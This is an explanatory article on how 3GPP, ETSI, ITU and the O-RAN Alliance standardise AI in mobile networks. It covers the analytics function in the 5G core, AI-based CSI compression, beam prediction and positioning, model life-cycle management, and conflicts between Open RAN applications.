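# How standards bodies and regulators govern AI in telecommunications

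## Who writes telecom standards and what makes them binding

Telecommunications standards specify how phones, base stations and network computers exchange signals, in enough detail to build from. They exist because no single company makes a whole mobile network. A visitor to Singapore may carry one maker's phone, connect through another maker's base station and prove her identity to a home operator on a different continent. Her call works only if all the companies involved have implemented the same radio signals and sequence of messages. In 1998 standards organisations from Asia, Europe and North America founded the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) so that countries and regions would stop developing separate standards, according to 3GPP Highlights' *Made for the Global Market*. The project has since written the specifications for 4G and 5G and is now working on 6G.

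Companies write most telecom standards through membership organisations, and nearly all of these standards are formally voluntary. They now cover a good deal of artificial intelligence, because operators use AI in every part of a network.

The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and the equipment that controls them. *Towards AI-Native RAN* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the operator China Mobile, lists the main uses of AI there: spreading phones across cells to balance the load, handing a moving phone to the next cell, saving energy, aiming radio beams and locating a phone. Most of the models have fewer than 10 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot's. The core network authenticates users, manages their sessions and routes traffic, and software there forecasts load and spots unusual behaviour. In operations, AI sorts alarms and looks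 for the causes of faults. In customer service, language models answer subscribers' questions or prompt call-centre staff.

Only some uses of AI in telecommunications need a standard. A base station can save energy with a model that its maker keeps private. But if a phone compresses its report on radio conditions with one neural network and the base station unpacks it with another, the two manufacturers have to agree on how the networks will work together. A customer service chatbot hardly interacts with other companies' equipment, and standards bodies have mostly left it to operators.

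### The bodies

| Body | Members | Output | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Companies and public bodies that belong to one of seven regional partners | Technical Specifications and Technical Reports, in dated Releases | No legal existence of its own; the partners publish its texts |
| ITU-T | States, with companies and universities alongside | Recommendations | Arm of a UN agency; voluntary unless a state adopts them |
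| ETSI | Companies, public administrations, research bodies | European Standards, specifications, reports | Non-profit association in France; one of three official EU standards bodies |
| O-RAN Alliance | Operators, suppliers, research institutes | Specifications for open interfaces inside the RAN | Industry alliance, no official status |
| TM Forum | Operators and their software suppliers | Interfaces and frameworks for operators' business and management systems | Industry association, no official status |
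| GSMA | Mobile operators, with suppliers as associates | Roaming and SIM documents, security schemes for equipment | Trade association, no official status |
| IETF | Individuals; no formal membership | RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols | No official status |

A standards body's official status is a poor guide to its influence. 3GPP specifies the whole mobile system but is not a legal entity. Status does help in some markets. ETSI reports that governments, regulators and public buyers widely adopt ITU Recommendations, and that many countries outside Europe make ITU texts a condition of market access. ETSI has an interest in saying this because it contributes its own specifications to ITU Recommendations. ETSI can also give a partner's finished specification official status by adopting it as an ETSI document under one type of agreement, as it has done with O-RAN Alliance text.

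Several of these bodies work on AI, and their work overlaps. The O-RAN Alliance has specified controllers that host AI applications for the radio network. Groups under ITU drew up general frameworks for machine learning and for networks that run themselves, and ETSI has had projects on automated management. Li and colleagues describe coordination between the bodies as slow and inefficient. 3GPP and the O-RAN Alliance have held a joint workshop on coordinating 6G, and a summary of it appears in the document list of 3GPP's *TSG SA Meeting #108*, from June 2025.

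### How 3GPP makes a rule

Under 3GPP's *Working Procedures* (2025), a company must join one of seven partners before it can join 3GPP itself. The partners are ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, TTA in Korea, TSDSI in India, and ARIB and TTC in Japan. A large corporate group can register several subsidiaries through several partners, and each subsidiary has a vote, up to 16 votes for the whole group and eight through any one partner.

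Three technical specification groups run 3GPP's work: RAN for radio, SA for services and overall architecture, and CT for the core network and terminals. Each has working groups that meet between the quarterly plenaries. According to 3GPP's calendar, the last plenaries of 2026 open in Boston on 7 December. The Project Co-ordination Group oversees all three groups, and only the seven partners can vote in it. It hears appeals and makes the final decision to adopt new work.

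Members make proposals to a group in numbered documents called contributions. To add a new subject to the programme, at least four members must support a description of its scope, schedule and expected documents. If the plenary approves it, any member can lodge a substantial objection until the end of the following month. If no one does, the co-ordination group adopts the subject.

The description requests approval for either a study item or a work item. A study item lets a group investigate a subject and ends in a Technical Report, which is mainly informative. A work item lets it write normative text, which a product must follow to conform, and ends in new or amended Technical Specifications. The verb "shall" marks an obligation. ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), the European edition of 3GPP's manual, carries a notice that bans "must" from ETSI documents, except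 in direct quotation.

An editor, called the rapporteur, starts a new specification at version 0.0.0. When the responsible group judges the text about 60 per cent stable, the plenary receives it as version 1.0.0 for information. At about 80 per cent, the plenary receives version 2.0.0 for approval. Once the plenary approves it, the first number changes to the Release number, so a new Release 20 specification becomes version 20.0.0.

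From then on, the only way to change the substance is through a change request. It consists of a cover sheet, giving the reason for the change and the consequence of refusing it, and the affected pages with the edits marked. According to 3GPP's *Change Requests*, any member can propose one, and the working group discusses it, often through several revisions. Once the working group has "agreed" the request, it goes to the plenary in the group's name instead of the member's. The plenary's approval is final, and the secretariat edits the change into a new version. After the plenaries freeze a Release, they accept only essential corrections to it, unless a meeting reaches consensus on an exception.

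In the last step, a regional partner publishes the text as its own standard, which gives it a legal publisher. 3GPP (2020) prints a notice on the cover of its own files that the partners have not approved the document and that it "shall not be implemented". Implementers are supposed to get their copy from a regional partner. The partners promise their best endeavours to convert each text into a standard of their own, and the rules urge them not to change the technical content. For example, the manual on working methods exists as a 3GPP report, as ETSI TR 121 900 and as a Japanese document, TTC's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2019), which is described on its first page as identical to 3GPP's. In practice, industry does not wait for this step; according to the manual, it implements the specifications almost in parallel with their writing.

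### One plenary in numbers

The SA group held its SA#112 plenary in Singapore from 9 to 12 June 2026. *Inside one plenary*, part of a course on the website What the Spec, lists 346 documents from 62 sources for the meeting. The plenary approved 199 of them, noted 68 and marked 60 as revised; the remaining 19 had other outcomes, such as postponement. Release 20 accounted for 140 documents and Release 21, which is to contain the first binding 6G text, for only 11. The Singapore meetings also settled the timetable for Release 21, according to ComSoc Techblog's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21*.

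Members proposed 53 new work items and 10 new studies, and the plenary approved 30 in total. These totals don't show how many proposals it rejected, because a proposal that its authors revise during the meeting returns under a new number. As *The new work* explains, one item can therefore count as two proposals but only one approval. This happened with an AI speech codec for satellite calls.

The 689 change requests affected 114 specifications. Nearly all of them arrived in 120 packs, and another 14 documents each carried a single request. (Counting only the requests in packs gives 673.) One pack held 23 changes on lawful interception, and the plenary approved it whole. No delegate reads 689 changes in four days. According to *The change requests*, a plenary approves the working group's judgement that a pack is ready. The technical argument has therefore mostly ended before the plenary opens,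 and a firm that cannot afford to send people to the working groups misses most of it.

One in ten of these change requests went to two specifications related to AI. The specification with the most requests, 46, describes a service layer that helps applications use machine learning, and the one on network data analytics received another 23.

All these counts come from the meeting's document list and the secretary's report, which is still a draft for comment (version 0.0.5). The two files agree on the 346 documents and the 120 packs. The draft is less reliable on smaller matters. *The report is a draft, and it shows* notes that the draft lists the previous meeting's report as approved in one line and as "Not concluded" in another.

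### Consensus and objections

3GPP defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interest", and adds that it need not mean unanimity. In practice, the chair judges which opposition is sustained and which part is important. The papers of 3GPP's *TSG SA Meeting #110* include a standing reminder to members to sustain objections only "as a very last resort".

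If consensus fails, the chair can call a vote. A proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count, so slightly more than 29 per cent can block it. If there are two options, the chair puts one to the vote first and the other only if the first fails, so both can fail. When a large majority faces a few objectors, the chair can instead use a working agreement. 3GPP posts the agreement on its website and work continues on the majority's approach, but an opponent can force a vote at the next meeting. If the agreement then gets less than 71 per cent, the group has to reverse every change based on it.

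A single objection does not stop a decision. At SA#112 the plenary asked SA2, the working group for system architecture, to propose names for the 6G interfaces, chiefly those between the radio and core networks, by September 2026. The next line of the draft report, which *What the meeting actually did* reproduces, is "Qualcomm objected to this decision," but the task stood. The secretary recorded no vote, no reasons and no other company's position, so the minutes don't show how many other members agreed with Qualcomm.

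Public bodies get no extra weight in standards meetings. The FirstNet Authority, the US agency responsible for an emergency services network, attended the June plenaries to represent public safety, much as a company represents its products. Ten public bodies asked in a paper that 6G be secure by design. The plenary noted the paper, which commits nobody to anything, and a revised version was no longer under consideration by the end of the meeting.

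### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Telecom standards are binding mainly because equipment has to interoperate. A phone whose first message does not match the format programmed into the base station gets no service, so that format needs no inspector to enforce it. This pressure applies only at the interface. Makers decide what happens inside their own equipment, and Li and colleagues place both the weights of an AI model and the way a company trains it outside the scope of standardisation. The pressure is also weaker where a specification offers options, because a product can conform without them.

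Operators can also make standards binding through purchase contracts. A tender for base stations can list specifications by number and Release, and the signed contract then obliges the supplier to meet them, whatever the legal standing of the body that wrote them. O-RAN Alliance and TM Forum documents can become binding this way. The obligation covers only what the buyer asks for, so a large operator can demand an optional feature or decide that it does not need a mandatory one.

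In certification, a third party does the checking. Laboratories test phones against 3GPP's test specifications under schemes such as the Global Certification Forum, and an operator may refuse to sell a phone that lacks the certificate. The GSMA has a scheme for the security of network equipment. The assurance a certificate gives depends on the tests behind it, and a single round of tests gives less assurance about an AI model that its maker later retrains.

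The last route is law. A regulator can make conformity compulsory, as countries do when they require ITU texts for market access, or offer the standard as a safe way to comply. In the EU, for example, a product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to conform. Law also shapes the standards themselves. 3GPP's rules require its specifications to include options that national or regional regulations demand, and discourage its groups from debating whether to include them. The specifications cover lawful interception, the subject of that 23-change pack, because states oblige operators to give the authorities access to communications.

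Anyone who implements a standard may have to pay for patent licences. A patent is essential to a standard when nobody can implement the standard without using the patented invention. 3GPP relies on its partners' patent policies. Members should declare patents they believe essential at the earliest opportunity, and the partners should encourage them to grant licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. At ETSI, members do this with an information statement and a licensing declaration, according to the chair's reminder at 3GPP's *TSG SA Meeting #107*. ETSI publishes the declarations but does not investigate whether the patents are essential, so a declaration shows only that the company believes its patent is essential, and a court might disagree.

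## AI in 5G: 3GPP specifies the data and controls around a model, not the model

3GPP brought AI into the 5G core network first, starting with an analytics function in Release 15. It then studied AI for the radio link between phone and base station in Release 18. In both areas, 3GPP has standardised the data that feeds a model, the form of its output and the signals that switch it on and off, and has left the model itself to the manufacturer.

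Juan Montojo of the chipmaker Qualcomm, the rapporteur for 3GPP's radio work, said at an ETSI conference in February 2025 that there were "no plans in sight" to specify AI models. Vendors and operators had used AI for some time as their own implementation choice, according to 3GPP's summary (2025). 3GPP's priorities were operator control, performance monitoring, activation and deactivation, data collection and testing. *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023), a late 3GPP draft of the radio study's report, already had a note in its scope that specific models are "left to implementation".

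### The analytics function in the core network

The Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) gathers data from the rest of the network and supplies other functions with statistics about the past and predictions about the future. 3GPP specifies it in TS 23.288, which ETSI published in Europe as *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024).

An article from Huawei and vivo in 3GPP's *Highlights* (2025) describes a typical request to the NWDAF. The policy control function sets the priority, bit rate and delay for each user's traffic. To choose settings for a video application, it sends the NWDAF an identifier for the type of analysis, a list of candidate settings, the application's identity and, optionally, a target for the user's quality of experience. The NWDAF collects data from the functions that manage sessions, track phones and carry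 user traffic, and from the application and the operator's management system. The data include the settings in force, phones' locations, measured network performance and the service users actually got. The NWDAF returns the candidate settings with a predicted quality of experience for each, valid for a stated time and area, and the policy control function picks one.

Another Release 19 service deals with signalling storms, in which phones or faulty network functions send so many control messages that they overwhelm the core. The NWDAF reports or predicts the abnormal message rate and can trace it to particular phones or base stations. The function that requested the analysis can then temporarily bar those phones or spread the load.

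3GPP's *Network Data Analytics Functional Description* for Release 18 divides the NWDAF into two logical functions: a training function that trains models, and an analytics function that runs them and delivers the results, a step called inference. An operator can therefore train in one data centre and run predictions at many sites. When the analytics function needs a model, it finds a training function in a locally stored list or through the network's discovery procedure, then requests the model or subscribes to it. That request can trigger more training of an existing model, according to 3GPP's *Procedure for ML Model Provisioning*. A separate coordination function, shown in 3GPP's *Reference Architecture for Data Analytics*, checks whether an analysis is already under way before it asks the NWDAF for a new one.

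Federated learning trains on data from many areas without copying it to one place. Under 3GPP's *Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs*, training functions in different areas each train on local data and share only models and learning results. This is horizontal federated learning, in which the participants hold the same kinds of data about different users. Release 19 added vertical federated learning, for participants that hold different kinds of data about the same users. For example, an operator may have a phone's signal quality, while a video service may have the number of times playback stalled. The two can train together without exchanging raw records, and each keeps its own model, which can have a different architecture from the other's.

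NTT DOCOMO's *Special Articles on 3GPP Release 18 Standardization Activities (2)* lists federated learning, accuracy monitoring and the exchange of analytics between operators for roaming phones as additions in Release 18. A 2026 draft change to 3GPP's TS 23.288 defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the total, with a loss value for continuous quantities. A good prediction can look wrong because the network acted on it. For example, if the NWDAF predicts an overload and the network moves users away in time, no overload happens. The draft therefore includes a feedback message that lets a function report that it acted on earlier analytics, and that this may have affected the data used to check their accuracy.

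Each supplier decides how its NWDAF produces results. A note in 3GPP's *23.501v20.2.0*, the specification of the overall 5G architecture, puts everything beyond the NWDAF's service interface outside 3GPP's scope. Two suppliers' products can therefore give the same operator different predictions and still both conform to the specification.

Base stations exchange predictions under similar rules. 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, the general description of the 5G radio network, lists energy saving, load balancing and handovers among the purposes. One base station can ask its neighbour for the predicted number of active users, the predicted load or the energy cost, and a neighbour that can supply everything requested "shall" start reporting. 3GPP does not specify the prediction method. For this work in Release 18, 3GPP (2025) lists 25 approved changes, counting revisions separately. Fourteen amend the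 protocol between neighbouring base stations, and the other 11 amend the architecture description and two more interface protocols.

### Three uses on the radio link

3GPP's study of AI for the radio link produced a technical report, TR 38.843. 3GPP opened the report in January 2022 and brought it under change control in December 2023, according to its record page, *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface*. The study used three applications of AI as test cases for a general framework.

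The most demanding use is channel feedback. A base station with many antennas can aim its signal at a phone only if it has a description of how radio waves travel between them. The phone measures known reference signals and reports the result, called channel state information (CSI), typically every 40 to 160 milliseconds. These reports take up uplink capacity, and they soon go out of date if the phone is moving. AI can help with either problem. In CSI compression, a neural network on the phone compresses the report into a short message and another network at the base station reconstructs it. In CSI prediction, a model on the phone forecasts the channel from past measurements.

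Beam prediction reduces how much a phone has to measure. At high frequencies, a base station sends narrow beams in many directions, and the phone measures them to find the best one. *5G-Advanced AI/ML Beam Management* (2024), by researchers at Nokia and the University of Oulu, points out that a larger set of beams requires more measuring and reporting, which drains the phone's battery. A model can estimate the strength of all the beams from measurements of a few, or forecast the best beam from earlier measurements. Release 19 supports both methods, and 3GPP allows the model to run in either the phone or the network.

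Positioning is the third use. Conventional methods calculate a phone's location from the arrival times and angles of signals, and they lose accuracy where walls or machinery block the direct path. In direct AI positioning, a model takes the received signal and outputs a location. In AI-assisted positioning, the model estimates an intermediate quantity, such as the arrival time or the chance that the direct path is clear, and a conventional method uses it to calculate the location.

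### Why compression is the hard case

Beam prediction, CSI prediction and positioning can use one-sided models, which run entirely in the phone or entirely in the network. CSI compression needs a two-sided model, in which the phone does the first part of the computation and the base station finishes it.

Current 5G compression uses a codebook in the specification. The phone sends an index, and the base station looks it up. With neural networks, the trained weights determine the code, so a base station can decode the message only if its decoder has learned the same code as the phone's encoder. The two makers may be rivals, and each has reasons to keep its design secret. An operator with base stations from two suppliers and phones with chips from five would have ten pairings to keep working, and more whenever a maker updated its model.

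*AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025) traces how 3GPP has tried to solve this. The Release 18 study considered training both halves together on one side, together across both sides, or separately. Joint training gives the most accurate reconstruction but is impractical among many vendors, and 3GPP gave low priority to studying over-the-air joint training across both sides. Release 19 therefore concentrated on separate training and found two workable approaches.

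3GPP can standardise a reference model. A phone maker then trains its encoder against the fixed reference decoder, and a base station maker trains its decoder against the fixed reference encoder. Alternatively, one maker can give the other training material, such as a dataset that pairs channel descriptions with the compressed messages they should produce. The receiving maker trains its own network to reproduce the pairs. In both cases, the phone and base station compare an identifier to confirm that the encoder and decoder come from the same reference model or dataset.

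The reference model does not fit easily with the February 2025 statement. 3GPP is considering both routes in Release 20, and for the first it may use the models in its standardised phone tests as the reference. Manufacturers would still ship their own neural networks, but a model in the specification would determine much of what those networks learn. In June 2026 3GPP also approved the start of work on an AI speech codec for satellite calls, which would need a model specific to 3GPP.

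### Running a model in a live network

3GPP specifies life-cycle management in more detail than any other part of the radio work. TR 38.843 divides it into five logical functions: data collection, training, storage, inference and management. The management function selects, activates, switches and deactivates models, and triggers a fallback to the conventional method when a model fails.

The network can give these commands in two ways. In functionality-based management, the phone reports which AI functions it supports, and the network turns a function on or off. The phone may have several models for that function and swap them without reporting the change to the network. In model-ID-based management, each model has an identifier, and the network can activate or replace individual models. The identifier can be purely logical, so a maker may still decide which physical model it refers to.

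The study also defined three levels of cooperation between phone and network. Level x involves no AI-specific cooperation, level y adds signalling, and level z lets the network send the phone a model over the air. Sending a model is difficult because the phone may be unable to run a model structure it has not supported before, and the phone's maker may not want to reveal the model format. According to *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Release 19 mostly stays at level y.

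Data collection starts with ordinary measurements. Thirty companies and institutes registered contacts for the discussion of beam prediction at a working group meeting in April 2024, and most favoured using the existing measurement framework for models in the network. 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI/ML in beam management* (2024) records Huawei's argument that the specification did not need to distinguish a measurement that feeds a model from one that supplies the correct answer for training. Lenovo added that a phone need not be told which beams the network-side model predicts, since it only measures what the base station configures.

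A model in the phone raises another problem, which 3GPP calls consistency between training and inference. If the model was trained on data from base stations whose beams point in certain directions, it will give the phone wrong predictions in a network that points them differently. The study listed several remedies. The network can give the phone an indication of its conditions, send a model trained under them, or let the phone try candidate models and keep the one that works when monitored.

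In an illustrative example, with numbers that do not come from a 3GPP test, a base station has 32 beams, and without AI the phone measures all of them in each round. With beam prediction, the phone measures 8 and a model estimates the other 24, which cuts measurements by 75 per cent. To check the model, the network has the phone measure all 32 beams in every tenth round. Ten rounds then take 9 × 8 + 32 = 104 measurements instead of 320, so monitoring reduces the saving to 67.5 per cent.

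A check counts as a hit if the strongest measured beam is among the model's top four. The network requires at least 17 hits in the last 20 checks. Suppose all of the last 20 checks were hits when a lorry parks in front of the base station and changes the reflections. The model then misses four checks in a row, the score falls to 16, and the network switches the model off and goes back to measuring all 32 beams. If a round takes 20 milliseconds, the switch happens within 0.8 seconds. Checking every fifth round would halve the delay but reduce the saving to 60 per cent.

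The hit rule in the example follows a metric from TR 38.843, and Huang and colleagues list the trade-off among the open problems. They also show by simulation that monitoring for poor results is not enough. In their test of CSI compression, a phone moved from a simulated small-cell street environment to one with large rooftop cells. A controller that switched to the model for the new environment improved the reconstruction by about 10 per cent. Without the switch, the score could still rise after the move because the new channel was simpler, so a monitor looking for a drop would have missed the mismatch. A monitor can also raise a false alarm, because a weak signal can lower the accuracy of a model that still fits its surroundings, and replacing that model would achieve nothing. Huang and colleagues propose also comparing the incoming data with the training data.

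Monitoring a two-sided model is even harder. The phone has the encoder but not the decoder, so it has no access to what the base station reconstructed. Giving the phone a copy of the decoder would solve that but make the phone considerably more complex.

### What the simulations found

The largest gains in the study are for positioning, in a simulated factory hall measuring 120 by 60 metres. Clutter density is the share of the floor that machinery covers, and clutter height is how tall the machinery is. "Error" in the table is the horizontal distance from the true position that 90 per cent of the estimates fall within.

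| Simulated conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| 40% clutter, 2 m high, AI-assisted positioning | Error under 0.4 m, against over 9 m for the conventional method |
| 60% clutter, 6 m high, direct or AI-assisted positioning | Error under 1 m, against over 15 m for the conventional method |
| Direct model trained with perfectly synchronised base stations, tested with a 50 ns synchronisation error | Error 10 to 40 times as large as with no synchronisation error |
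| Direct model moved to a new random version of the environment, retrained with 1.3–2.5% of a full dataset | Error 3.15 to 10.89 times that of full training |
| Same move, retrained with 34–50% of a full dataset | Error 1.22 to 2.70 times that of full training; 8.88 times in one company's results |

According to the report, the first two rows apply when training and test conditions match. A radio signal travels 15 metres in 50 nanoseconds, so a model trained on perfect timing fails when the clocks drift. Training on imperfect timing helps a good deal. A direct model trained with a 50-nanosecond timing error did better when the timing error in the test was smaller. But a factory that wants the accuracy in the first two rows has to collect data in its own hall, with reliable true locations, and perhaps repeat the work when someone moves the machines. Retraining a model for a new environment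 can also make it less accurate in the old one. In three companies' results, the error in the old environment at least tripled.

The case for CSI compression is weaker. 3GPP scores it by squared generalised cosine similarity (SGCS), which compares the original channel description *w* with the reconstruction *w̃*:

SGCS = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖² ‖w‖²)

Shafi, Larsson and colleagues, most of whom work for equipment makers and operators, report in *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025) that the gains from AI compression in Release 18 were too modest to justify a two-sided model. In Release 19, ten companies compared AI compression with the best Release 16 codebook and reported SGCS gains of 1.4 to 21.4 per cent. SGCS measures how closely the reconstructed channel vector matches the original, from 0 when they have nothing in common to 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.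 An encoder that needs fewer than 10 million arithmetic operations achieved most of the gain, which makes it more plausible for a phone. The companies used their own models, so the wide range partly reflects differences in design. A higher SGCS also doesn't translate directly into faster downloads.

The Release 18 study did not thoroughly compare AI-based CSI prediction with conventional prediction, so 3GPP extended the study before specifying anything. Shafi and colleagues describe the benefits of beam prediction and positioning as "tangible", and 3GPP went on to specify both.

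All these results come from simulations, and different simulators produce different data. Gao and colleagues trained CSI feedback models on data from a simulator that traces individual rays through a modelled place. Without adjustment, the models failed on data from a second simulator, which generates channels statistically. Further training on some of the second simulator's data recovered most of the loss, and models with an attention mechanism, the technique behind language models, performed best. 3GPP's study has the same limits. It specified detailed simulation settings but no common dataset or baseline model, and Gao and colleagues note that most research still tests a model on the dataset that trained it. A live network will differ from both simulators, which is a good reason for 3GPP's extensive work on monitoring and fallback.

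### Who controls data gathered on phones

A chip or phone maker that trains a model for its phones needs measurements from many phones in many networks. The phones can send this data "over the top", as ordinary internet traffic to the maker's server, or through a standardised 3GPP procedure that the operator manages. Montojo described the standardised route as a complement to the over-the-top one.

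The summary of his talk lists five principles for this work, which operators had pushed for:

1. Data must be secure, and their integrity and confidentiality assured.
2. Collection must respect privacy, anonymity and user consent.
3. Operators keep control of the standardised transfer of data, including data for training models on phones. They can start, manage and end a transfer without needing a service-level agreement.
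4. Operators have full visibility of standardised data.
5. The design must be future-proof and extensible.

3GPP compares some of these with principles in the EU's AI Act. The third and fourth are the contentious ones. Operators have an interest in them because the data consume radio capacity and describe how their networks perform. Makers worry about disclosing proprietary information, since the data they select for training can reveal how their models work. TR 38.843 reflects this concern in a note that the study should consider whether such disclosure is feasible.

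Both principles cover only *standardised* data, which leaves a large gap. A maker that finds the operator's control too intrusive can continue to collect data over the top. As of February 2025, 3GPP planned to study "partial visibility" for non-standardised data and how operators could control the growing volume of collection. The principles direct how 3GPP designs its procedures, but they bind a product only where normative text includes them.

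### Should 3GPP specify models?

The main argument for not standardizing models is competition. Base station and chip makers compete on performance, and a compulsory model would remove much of their reason to improve it. Huang and colleagues warn that if a standard includes reference models, makers may have to wait for a new version of the standard before they can use a better architecture. With a single model, makers would also be less able to adapt AI to different surroundings, which is its main advantage. 3GPP has long specified how well a receiver must perform while leaving its algorithms to the maker, so leaving AI models to makers continues that practice. Under the study's testing plan, equipment with AI should meet or exceed existing minimum requirements.

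However, if a network has no information about a phone's models, its operator has trouble explaining their behaviour. With functionality-based management, an operator may find that thousands of phones have started choosing poor beams but have no signal indicating whether their maker has just changed a model. The study left open how much information the network should have. Monitoring detects such a failure only after it has begun, and the simulation by Huang and colleagues showed that it can still miss it.

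The more serious objection is that trained models are hard to test. A laboratory can check a conventional algorithm against a set of channel conditions and be fairly confident that it will behave similarly in others. The positioning results show how quickly that confidence can prove wrong for a trained model. Without a common dataset, it is also hard to compare the gains that different companies report, and Gao and colleagues point to conflicting results in research on channel prediction. For two-sided models, testers must also decide which decoder to use with a phone's encoder. *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) identified this as an area for deeper study, and the test models under discussion in Release 20 would address it.

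The current policy looks right for one-sided models, because a bad beam prediction mostly hurts one phone's connection and the network can return to a method that everyone has implemented. But the two halves of a two-sided model would not work together if 3GPP left both entirely open, so it has to standardise a model, a dataset or something equivalent. Huang and colleagues hope that 3GPP will eventually find specifications that guarantee interoperability without fixing a reference model.

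### Where the Releases stand

3GPP completed the features and core specifications of Release 19 in September 2025, and the protocols became stable that December. The normative text covers three AI features for the radio link: beam management, CSI prediction and positioning. Work on performance requirements and phone conformance tests was due to continue through 2026. The contents list of 3GPP's Release 19 summary, which 3G4G (2026) published in April, has eight entries under AI, including model transfer, core network support, model management and a protocol for collecting data from the function that carries user traffic.

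Release 20 includes a work item on CSI compression that began in June 2025 and is scheduled to run through 2027. According to *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025), it covers compression across antennas and frequencies but, unlike the original idea, leaves out changes over time. In May 2026 the working group was still discussing how rival makers would exchange training material. Release 20 also contains the first 6G studies, including contested proposals for AI agents in the core network. Montojo expected AI to be in the Release 21 specifications "from day 1".

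Several 3GPP groups had defined AI terms and services for their own parts of the system, so 3GPP set up a study on AI/ML consistency alignment, FS_AIML_CAL, to look for contradictions. A December 2025 draft of its report, TR 22.850, found no critical inconsistencies in terminology (3GPP, 2025). The groups differed mostly in emphasis. For example, the radio group counts testing as part of training, while the management group treats it as a separate stage. The draft proposed common definitions of terms such as "ML model" and "federated learning" for 3GPP's general vocabulary.

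Three groups, covering the core network, management and applications, had each specified services for training, inference and performance checks, and three had specified data collection. The draft lists these services side by side and states that nobody had analysed in detail whether they overlap or conflict. An operator that buys products built to all of these specifications may have to check this itself. The study had its own agenda item at the SA plenary in June 2026, but no member submitted a paper under it, as *The new work* notes.

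## Open RAN: interfaces for AI applications from other vendors

Because 3GPP leaves algorithms to manufacturers, an operator usually gets them from the company that built its base stations. 3GPP's specifications for self-organising networks let the operator set performance targets, but the manufacturer's software determines how to meet them. An operator that finds a better load-balancing algorithm elsewhere has no standard way to install it.

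AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded the O-RAN Alliance in 2018, according to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's first author, Chih-Lin I of China Mobile, co-chairs the Alliance's Technical Steering Committee, so this is an insider's account. The Alliance specified the link between the radio unit, which sends and receives the signal, and the distributed unit, which does much of the signal processing, so that an operator can buy them from different makers. It also specified controllers that run applications from outside suppliers. Operators expected more competition, lower costs and less dependence on a few large vendors.

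### Two controllers and four interfaces

The slower controller, called the non-real-time RAN intelligent controller, handles decisions that take more than a second. It is part of the operator's management system and hosts applications called rApps, which can use weeks of data from many cells to train models and set policy. The near-real-time controller works in loops of 10 milliseconds to one second and hosts xApps, which use recent measurements to steer individual cells and users.

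Faster decisions stay inside the base station, where the distributed unit assigns radio resources to phones in each time slot. A round trip to an outside controller can take longer than the slot allows. Researchers have proposed a third kind of application, the dApp, that would run in the base station. The Alliance's research group has studied dApps, but its reports are not binding.

| Interface | Connects | Carries |
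|---|---|---|
| O1 | Base stations and the management system | Performance data |
| R1 | rApps and the slower controller's platform | Data and services for registering, training and deploying models |
| A1 | The slower and the faster controller | Policies and model management |
| E2 | The faster controller and base stations | Measurements one way, instructions the other |

Chih-Lin I and colleagues trace an energy-saving decision through these interfaces, for a base station whose large antenna array wastes power at night. Performance data reach the management system over O1, and a model trained on them estimates how many antennas each site needs. An rApp registers the model through R1 and uses it to work out how far each array can shrink without hurting service. The slower controller sends these limits over A1 as a policy. An xApp then uses E2 to read current measurements and request a configuration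 within the limits. The distributed unit applies the change to the radio unit. Later O1 data show how much energy the operator saved and whether the model needs retraining.

In tests for *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026), the A1 policy set thresholds that encouraged an xApp to switch cells off or on. A service-quality score fell to about 75 per cent when traffic began to rise, then recovered to about 96 per cent as the xApp switched cells back on. Saving energy can also reduce users' speeds. *ONDT* (2026), which describes a virtual copy of an Open RAN network, reports that an rApp saved about 35 per cent of energy by switching off spare cells, while throughput outages rose by 3 to 4 percentage points.

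The O-RAN Alliance standardises the platform that hosts applications and the interfaces, but leaves the algorithms to application developers. 3GPP takes a similar approach to models, but Open RAN allows the algorithm to come from a company other than the base station's manufacturer.

### How two sound applications can clash

Suppose an operator buys an energy-saving application from one supplier and a load balancer from another. Cells A and B overlap, and each can carry 100 units of traffic (the numbers are invented). The energy saver switches a cell off whenever its neighbour could carry both cells' traffic at a load of 90 or less. The load balancer moves users from any cell with a load above 80 to its least loaded neighbour.

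When A carries 50 units and B carries 35, the total is 85, so the energy saver switches B off and its users move to A. The load balancer then detects a load of 85 on A and picks the neighbour with the lowest load, which is B at zero. If its list still shows B as available, it tells phones to move there, and the handovers fail because B has stopped transmitting. If the network turns B back on to receive them, the total is still 85, so the energy saver switches B off again. This loop continues as long as the total stays between 80 and 90, even though both applications are working as designed.

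The Alliance's specification for the faster controller distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts, as Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values, as when an energy saver lowers a cell's transmit power while a coverage application raises it. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same part of the network. Implicit conflicts arise in less obvious ways and are the hardest to detect. The clash over cell B is indirect, because one application changes the cell's on/off state and the other changes handover settings, so a controller that only checks for conflicting values of the same parameter would miss it.

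The specification requires the faster controller to detect and resolve all conflicts between its xApps, for example by rejecting or modifying an instruction. The Alliance has published more detailed guidance mainly as studies. Its first report on the subject, announced in *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024), covers only conflicts between xApps over E2 and recommends further normative work. In July 2026 the Alliance added a first report on conflicts between services on R1 and a second version of its study of conflicting A1 policies, according to *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026).

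The controller vendor therefore has to work out how to recognise an indirect conflict, and the vendor or operator decides which application takes priority. If the energy saver runs as an rApp that sends A1 policies and the load balancer runs as an xApp, the 2024 report does not cover their conflict either.

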